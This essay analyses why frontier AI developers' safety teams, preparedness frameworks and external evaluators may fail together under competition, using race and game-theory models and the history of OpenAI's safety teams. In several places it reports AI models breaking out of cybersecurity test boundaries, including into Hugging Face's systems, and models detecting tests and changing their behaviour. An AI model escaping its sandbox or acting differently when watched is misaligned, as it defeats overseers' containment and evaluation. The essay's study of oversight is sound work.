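# Why Safety Teams, Preparedness Frameworks and External Evaluators May Not Prevent an AI Catastrophe

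## The three safeguards and the argument against relying on them

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Their newest models write software, carry out research and operate computers for long stretches without human direction. Such abilities could also help someone build a biological weapon or break into industrial control systems, and a model might do such damage without being asked to.

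The amount of damage that counts as a catastrophe is partly a matter of convention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts on average gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance within five years if companies and governments added no new protections. The study presents these figures as averaged opinions, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against.

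Developers rely on three safeguards against an AI catastrophe. A safety team is a group of employees who work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of their company's models. A preparedness framework is a written policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what protections they require. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims. METR, a research non-profit, is a prominent example.

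Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In the early version described in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a company sets its risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific protections at each, and is prepared to pause development or release if those protections are not in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 calls for the same kinds of safeguard.

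### One model, from training to release

Suppose the maker of a new model called Heron follows OpenAI's framework, which describes the chain of decisions in some detail. (OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so specifics may change.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

During research, Heron learns partly by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards the model for completing tasks. Some tasks let it run code or use other software. The main protection at this stage is a sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps the model away from outside systems. The safety team's job is to look for signs of dangerous abilities or behavior.

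What the framework requires depends on what the staff believe Heron can do. OpenAI recognises two capability thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical level opens a route with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help. High capability requires security controls during development and full safeguards before release. Critical capability requires safeguards during development too, and OpenAI's guideline is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. So if nobody suspects that Heron is close to Critical, training can continue with few requirements under the framework. OpenAI has since moved towards requiring more.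 In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it was still working on the rules.

External evaluators play little part in most of this, although since the launch of GPT-4 OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints, which are saved copies of an unfinished model.

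Next, the company's own staff start to use Heron, often before any customer hears of it. This stage, called internal deployment, can expose faults that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored access to a limited group. In Heron's case, the safety team would do this monitoring. Outsiders have only recently gained a view of internal deployment. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four outside groups, including METR.

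Before release, staff put Heron through automated tests with passing marks set in advance. They try to draw out the model's best performance by testing a version that almost never refuses and giving it the best available tools. This is called elicitation. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of OpenAI. If the group concludes that Heron has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stronger protections.

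The chief executive or a designee, not the group, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same person appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group's participation. The board may reverse a decision.

OpenAI brings in an external evaluator if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing and if such testing is available and feasible. METR (2026) received remote access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, and to the model's unedited written reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public account. Under OpenAI's framework, an evaluator's findings may inform the decision about Heron, but the evaluator has no vote. Other developers divide authority somewhat differently. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's board and a separate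 body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the company's risk report when the case for going ahead rests partly on the model adding little to the danger rivals' models already pose.

### What makes a cause structural

If Heron caused a catastrophe, people would ask who had made the mistake. The argument against relying on the three safeguards starts from the possibility that this question has no good answer. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noted that analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Misuse means using AI unethically, usually with malice, as when someone forges a video to disrupt an election. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to one agent whose conduct needs correcting,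 either a criminal who should be deterred or an engineer who should have been more patient, competent or cautious.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding structure, meaning the environment in which people act and the incentives they face. They argued that in many situations, the level of risk would hardly change if one agent behaved differently. After an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set off the snow.

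A structural cause lies in incentives, competition or the distribution of power and information, and would persist if equally careful people replaced those involved. To test whether a harmful outcome had a structural cause, we can imagine new people in every relevant post, all careful by a good professional standard, with the same deadlines, rivals, reporting lines and available information. If the outcome would probably have been much the same, its cause was structural.

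Uber's fatal self-driving crash of early 2018 passes this test. Investigators established that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but that engineers had switched the brake off. Commentators had initially blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Replacement engineers would have faced the same pressures.

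Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more engineers, or more capable ones, might have helped. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats the crash as partly an accident and partly a product of incentives. One reader objected to calling it even partly an accident, arguing that the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. The reply was that malice, incompetence and incentives often combine. That seems right, so finding a structural cause does not clear anyone of blame. It does matter for prevention, because dismissing the engineers would have left the next team under the same pressure.

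Some incidents that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 fail the test. Two outside testing partners had found that OpenAI models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests and reached the public internet. OpenAI attributed this to how the testers had configured and controlled the tests, combined with the models' growing abilities. Nobody stood to gain from a gap in the boundary, and a more careful engineer would probably have found it by checking before the run. On the published facts, better people or better checklists would have changed the outcome. We would need to revise that conclusion if the same mistake kept recurring at companies with different staff, because an error made by many different people usually has a cause outside any one of them.

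### The argument in steps

The argument against relying on the three safeguards is that their likely failures resemble the Uber crash more than the faulty test boundary.

1. A developer gains from speed and bears only part of the harm that a catastrophe would do.
2. Rivals punish delay, by taking the customers, investment and influence that a slower developer gives up.
3. Developers and evaluators find it hard to measure a model's danger before someone has to decide what to do with it.
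4. Each safeguard depends on the developer for authority, information or money.
5. The safeguards therefore weaken together, and they do so when the need for them is greatest.

Suppose Heron's test results are ambiguous and a competitor has just released a strong model. The safety team asks for another month but cannot insist on it. The chief executive can estimate what the month will cost, but nobody can say with confidence what danger it would avert. The framework's requirements depend on whether Heron has crossed a threshold, and the people who judge that depend on the chief executive for their positions. The outside evaluator has seen only what the company chose to show. Nobody has been careless or dishonest, but the same competitive pressure has weakened all three safeguards at once, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure.

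Developers have endorsed parts of the argument. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, reasoning that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks for collective action among developers and government measures that shift their incentives. OpenAI has also made an admission that bears on the difficulty of measurement, after one of its unreleased models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

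Saeri and colleagues found that experts assign most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governing bodies but consider users and the general public the most exposed. The study links this mismatch to misaligned incentives. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) points out that oversight requires an overseer who can evaluate the system, and notes that recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and found that developers' voluntary commitments had the weakest institutional design, though he cautions that he cannot tell from his sample whether the cause is the models' capability or that companies wrote the rules for themselves.

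The fifth step depends on all four of the others. If danger were easy to measure, a board or a government could see it and object in time. If a safeguard had its own legal power, access and funds, commercial pressure on the developer would not automatically become pressure on the safeguard. Someone who wants to defend or strengthen the safeguards could therefore start with any of the four premises. The evidence for each premise follows, beginning with competition.

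People who cite the argument often fail to distinguish between three conclusions it might support if its premises hold. The most modest is that the safeguards may be insufficient, meaning that they prevent some harm but leave too large a chance of catastrophe. The fifth step directly supports this conclusion.

A stronger conclusion is that the safeguards are useless, meaning that every important decision would be the same without them. One clear exception would refute this. A possible exception is the slowdown reported in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer, after the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that a model named Astra might meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. How much of that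 slowdown the framework caused is open to dispute.

The boldest conclusion is that the safeguards do harm. They might reassure the public and legislators who would otherwise demand something stronger, or distort what a company reports. Anthropic gave a version of the second worry as a reason for changing its own policy, saying it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold because doing so would have triggered burdensome protections or even a pause. But to show that the safeguards do harm overall, a critic must also say what would have existed without them. False reassurance could do great harm if the alternative was strict regulation, but it did much less if the alternative was nothing, in which case the laws that have since drawn on company frameworks count in the safeguards' favour.

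## How competition changes what a careful developer does

Even without competitors, a developer may reject a precaution that would benefit society. Suppose a company could delay a new model at a cost of $10 billion, and the delay would cut the chance of a $5 trillion harm by one percentage point. The expected benefit to society would be $50 billion, five times the cost. But the company is worth $500 billion and can't lose more than that, so its own expected benefit is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Since that is less than the $10 billion cost, the company does not delay.

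Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a decision an externality. Legal liability can only partly reduce this externality, because no court can collect $5 trillion from a company worth $500 billion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the legal term "judgment-proof" for firms whose assets cannot cover the harm they might do. Liability has more effect on larger companies, and in the example, one worth more than $1 trillion would choose to delay.

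Competition raises the cost of a delay to the company and reduces the benefit. Customers who leave during the delay may not come back, although society loses little when they move to a rival. The delay also prevents less harm if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If the delay then cuts the chance of harm by only half a percentage point, the company's expected gain falls to $2.5 billion and society's falls to $25 billion. The delay is still worthwhile for society, but the company has even less reason to choose it.

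### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of how rivalry affects precautions, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

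In this model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A developer can have a high e without hating its rivals, if it sincerely believes that it is the responsible company and that they would misuse a powerful AI. This belief has the same effect in the model as greed.

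Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Both have chosen the same safety level s. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. That costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

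se/μ = 1/2, and therefore s = μ/(2e).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its choice alone. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams settle on a safety level of one half and run a 50% risk of disaster. Each still wins half the time, as it would if both had chosen complete safety, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Losses to outsiders play no part in this result, which comes from rivalry alone between teams that count a disaster as the loss of everything they were competing for.

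Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for any number of teams and for three states of knowledge. In the formulas below, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the best team's lead over the second.

| What teams know | Safety level | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everybody's | Δ/e, for the leader | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

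No safety level can exceed 1, so the probabilities hold only for small μ: below en in the first row, below en − e + 1 in the second and below e in the third. Above those limits the first probability is zero, the second becomes (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), and the third gains an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). With μ = 1, they give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
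|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

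Less intuitively, knowing how capable its rivals are can make a team less careful. A team has no special reason to take risks if it does not know it is behind, or to hurry if it does not know its rival is close. If a leader has capability 0.8 and a runner-up has 0.7, both know these figures, and e = 1, the runner-up can win by dropping its precautions unless the leader first drops nearly all of its own. The leader's safety level therefore falls to 0.1. If the runner-up's capability were 0.2, the leader could keep a safety level of 0.6.

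The model makes several strong assumptions: the winner takes everything, only the winner can cause a disaster, every precaution slows a team down, and the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. Later models relax these assumptions, and some of the results change.

### How much the prize matters

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, replaces the winner-take-all race with a contest in which arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. Three developers each decide how much of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to use for making models more capable during a "takeoff", in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, a developer one year ahead of two level rivals wins the commercial prize 55% of the time, compared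 with a third of the time when all three are level. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all three have at stake.

Slower research gives safety research more time, so in Gan's baseline each month of delay removes some hazard. A developer accepts another month only if it removes enough. For a group bound by a common rule, "enough" is r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profit. For a developer racing against N − 1 others, it is

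Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. In the baseline, the common rule's hurdle is 0.25% a month and the racing developer's is 8.3%. Of that 8.3%, impatience accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 comes from the externality, since each developer counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and the remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

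The racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. That rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and ignores harm to anyone else, so in this model even purely selfish companies would want a rule that slowed them all down.

These figures illustrate a mechanism but do not measure how hard real companies race, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, and the contest accounts for 44% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the baseline. The 44% and 65% are averages, because the share depends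 on whether one removes the contest or the externality first. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race.

In the baseline, the risk is 53% with two developers and 81% with four. Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given speed fixed as the number of developers changes. If each new developer adds its own hazard instead, individual developers may slow down as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

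In the same model, if one careful developer alone slows to the pace the common rule would set, its two rivals cut the share of compute they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the rule would achieve by binding all three developers. But when the prize for winning is small compared with the value each company keeps regardless of who wins, modest restraint by one company makes the others speed up.

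Specialists agree that competition is dangerous, but their opinions don't establish how dangerous it is. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest of 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that these dynamics would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments added no new protections.

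### Safety knowledge spent on speed

Better safety research may not make AI systems safer when developers compete, because it lets a developer either be safer at the same speed or go faster at the same risk. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the model with a hypothetical puzzle in which a breakthrough makes many AI systems cheap to align with human values, and every company learns of it. Several years later, the systems on the market are as risky as before. The companies have used the improvement to increase performance, because each feared that the others would do the same.

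People who wear seatbelts or bicycle helmets may take more risks, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competition among developers can cancel all the benefit of a safety advance, provided that they can still gain performance by accepting more risk. A developer already at the limit of what it can build can't trade the advance for more performance, so its systems become safer. Small advances therefore help most among reckless developers, who are already at that limit, and may help least among moderately careful ones, who have been holding back. Only a large advance is sure to help in both cases. In the model, a breakthrough can even increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice.

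In Gan's model the loss is smaller. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and developers keep the same speed, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But the developers respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the range of improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled 26–34% of the gain. On these figures safety research is still well worth doing, but predictions based on laboratory results alone will overestimate its effect.

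A great deal depends on how quickly safety becomes harder as models improve. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied developers that buy compute and divide it between performance p and safety s:

p = B·Xₚ^β and s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ).

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute spent on performance and safety, A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. The important term is θ, which determines how much more compute safety requires as performance improves. Among identical developers, more expensive compute makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β, because developers then give up more performance than safety. When θ is below α/β, cheaper compute makes the outcome safer. Jensen and colleagues found this strong regularity by solving the model numerically for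 many cases, but they did not prove it as a theorem.

Their results also bear on a common defence of careful developers that compete at the frontier, which is that the world is safer with a careful company in front. An overwhelming lead does make the outcome safer, because the leader can take precautions without a rival close enough to threaten it. A narrow lead may be worse than none. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, explains that laggards may then find it worthwhile to catch up by trading safety for performance. For similar reasons, subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety overall. The defence therefore depends on the size of the lead as well as on how careful the leader is.

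### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In 2019, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield called for AI companies to cooperate on responsible development. How hard that would be depends on how each company's payoff changes with its own choice and the choices of others. In the tables below, two developers, A and B, each choose either to wait for better safeguards or to rush. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are illustrative.

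Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A rushes** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both therefore rush and get a payoff of 1, though both would have got 3 by waiting. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has this structure whenever rushing is each developer's best choice regardless of what the others do, yet all of them would prefer that everyone hold back. Developers can't rely on each other's promises to wait unless something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds.

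In a stag hunt, named for hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, rushing is still the best reply to a rival that rushes, but waiting is the best reply to one that waits. Developer A should wait if it believes B is at least 50% likely to wait. The two developers lack assurance that the other will wait, and a credible way to check on each other could provide it without any penalty.

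The tables differ only in what a developer gets by rushing alone. Suppose rushing alone is worth 5 if there is no disaster and nothing if there is one. Its expected value is then 4 if the chance of disaster is 20%, and 2 if it is 60%. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the chance passes 40%. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has doubted that AI is a race worth winning. One way to make that doubt precise is to say that if rushing is dangerous enough, even a selfish company should not want to be the only one doing it.

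Each developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. One that puts the chance of disaster at 5% expects a payoff of 4.75 from rushing alone, so it will treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. A developer may also accept that haste is generally dangerous but believe it can hurry more safely than the others. If several careful companies make honest but differing estimates, the most optimistic of them sets the pace. Replacing its staff with equally careful people would help only if the new staff were less optimistic, and another company would then be the most optimistic. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups.

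Real developers also make the choice repeatedly, which changes the analysis. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two thresholds.

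- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. This threshold is the profit growth that each gives up when both slow to the pace of safety research.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The upper threshold is the growth a firm gives up by slowing alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the firms are in something like a stag hunt, where both would earn more by pacing but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Below 0.5, both earn more by racing, so any reason to stop them must come from the harm to other people, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the firms' calculations. Even in this low range, the hazard may be far larger than the public would accept.

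Pacing can survive in the middle range because each firm threatens to race if the other does, but the threat works only if cheating is detected in time. Fudenberg and Koh therefore include in their model a fixed period before deployment when each firm can hide its newest capabilities. The longer this period, the bigger the lead a firm that cheats can build before its rival reacts, and if it is too long, pacing collapses. This matters in practice because developers use their strongest models internally before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the time that capabilities stay hidden.

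This conclusion about information seems to contradict the one from 2013 because the two models let developers use information differently. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them more afraid of losing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose repeatedly and can use what they learn to reward rivals that show restraint and punish those that don't. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that revealing capabilities has opposing effects on risk, one of which is that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart. Jensen and colleagues, describing an earlier version of that work, report that openness lowers risk except in highly rivalrous races where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The repeated game seems the better guide for AI developers, who watch each other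 constantly and can change course within weeks.

It is harder to tell which game's payoffs developers face. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint rush, so these statements fit either game. Anthropic's decision to withdraw its commitment to pause also fits either game, because waiting alone is the worst outcome in both. A better test would be whether a developer stayed slow once it had proof that the others had slowed.

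### The race to the top

Some people expect competition to favour safety. They argue that a developer that takes visible care will attract customers, insurers and staff, and that its rivals will have to match it. They call this a race to the top. Jensen and colleagues' model allows for this when θ is low or even negative, where only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it were fast but unsafe.

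Whether the example carries over depends on who gets hurt. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a product's buyers from accidents that harm strangers, and finds that markets are much better at discouraging the first kind. A firm that buys a coding agent will care a great deal whether the agent deletes the firm's files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help someone else make a pathogen. The two concerns overlap, because an agent that ignores its instructions is both a poor product and a possible danger, so customers will pay for some, but probably not all, of the research needed to reduce catastrophic risk.

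Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing large losses, but their policies typically exclude catastrophic ones. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a stake in the question, thinks insurers could restrain developers but doubts they will without legislation.

Staff are scarce and can leave, which gives them some power over an employer that neglects safety. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on slowing frontier AI development. They addressed it to the US government and asked for an international effort to develop tools for pacing it, which suggests they did not think pressure on their employers would be enough.

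Rivals do imitate one another, as they did when they followed Anthropic in adopting safety frameworks. But writing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up months of a lead. In Gan's model, where imitation does slow a company down, rivals only partly match a careful developer's caution. Competition may well spread the precautions that take little time, whereas a safety team that finds something alarming in a model shortly before release usually needs more time.

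## What an internal safety team can and cannot stop

A safety team with its own staff and computers can run more tests or build a new protection, but only someone with authority over the release can delay it to give the team more time.

### What the team needs and what it produces

A safety team depends on its employer for access to models, computing power, staff and early notice of what the company plans to train or release. The team needs versions of the model that don't refuse dangerous requests, because tests of the public version may only measure how reliably it refuses. A shortage of one resource can waste the others. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. A laboratory trial with human volunteers takes weeks, so a team with nine days can't run one, however many people and computers it has. The time available may be shrinking.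 In a July 2026 memo that Wired obtained, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the demands on safety were increasing because the company was training models much faster and releasing them more often.

The safety team reports what a model can do, builds protections such as filters and monitoring software, and recommends whether to go ahead. Its inexpensive protections probably prevent the most harm. A filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen works even if the chief executive isn't worried about pathogens, and few managers will object to it if it delays nothing. The team can also design expensive protections, but senior management has to agree to pay for them. For example, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face breach had a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

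### Advice, a veto and a duty to report

OpenAI and Anthropic give their safety staff different formal powers. OpenAI's 2025 framework relies on the Safety Advisory Group, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy a model.

| | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
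|---|---|---|
| Power over a release | Makes a recommendation to the chief executive | Decides jointly with the chief executive |
| If the chief executive disagrees | The chief executive decides | The policy does not specify |
| Length of appointment | One year, renewable | None stated |
| What the board receives | A view of the process, and any report its safety committee requests | Each risk report, the decision on it and the internal feedback |

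Advice can change a decision by giving the chief executive new information, or by creating a record that would be embarrassing to have ignored. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of its recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. But advice has little effect on a chief executive who already knows the facts and weighs them differently. The company that turned down the $10 billion delay could have done so while accepting every figure in its safety team's report.

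A veto deals with that case, because the release can't go ahead until the holder agrees. Anthropic's joint decision looks like a veto, since the policy names nobody who can approve a risk report in the officer's place. However, the policy has no rule for a deadlock and doesn't protect the officer from dismissal. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, but also has more to lose if the company falls behind. An officer who blocked several releases over false alarms would soon be under pressure to leave. If the chief executive can replace the holder, a veto may be little more than strong advice.

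A duty to report to the board informs people who can overrule the chief executive. Anthropic's executives must send the board their decisions without being asked. OpenAI's board committee may request whatever it needs, but directors can't ask about a dispute they have never heard of. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new chair, Bret Taylor, replied that a law firm's review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman in November 2023 over concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't settle whether the directors had accurate information.

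A board's legal power can be weak in practice. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board may be unable to stop a release that the chief executive, the investors and most of the staff want.

Both companies also let individual employees report violations of their policies. Anthropic's procedure is more detailed. Staff may report anonymously and choose who receives the report. If it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, the possible recipients must include a director. The board gets a quarterly account of all reports, including those that investigators could not substantiate. A March update (Anthropic, 2026) added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help employees who have doubts but don't want to accuse a colleague.

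These channels work best for someone who has seen a rule broken, and less well for someone who thinks a permitted decision is reckless. When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, some decisions that would have violated its policy became permitted. The company can now release a model without the protections its abilities warrant, if it publishes its reasoning and the right people approve.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

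In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem in four years and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured up to that point. Because this amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the company grew, falling to 2% if the total increased tenfold.

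The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the compute it had been promised. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do, and OpenAI said that spreading the team's members across its research would help it meet its safety goals.

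In October 2024 OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a team that advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Fortune reported that its staff went to other teams. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was resigning because he wanted more freedom to publish and thought his research would have more effect from outside. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

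Two other groups outlasted these. The Preparedness team, which OpenAI set up in October 2023, tested models for catastrophic risks. Its head moved to other work in April 2025. OpenAI advertised for a replacement that December and filled the post early in 2026. Mission Alignment, a small team formed in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and reassigned its members, according to *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026). The company called this a routine reorganisation and made Achiam its chief futurist, but he resigned in July.

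In a larger change later that month, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, and the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Chen's explanation, reported in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), was that safety staff would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. This is a serious argument, because a separate team that first sees a model when it is nearly finished can do little except object, while a safety researcher who works on the training run may be able to fix the problem. But the executive who settles conflicts between safety and speed is now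 also responsible for research, and may settle them before anyone higher up hears about them.

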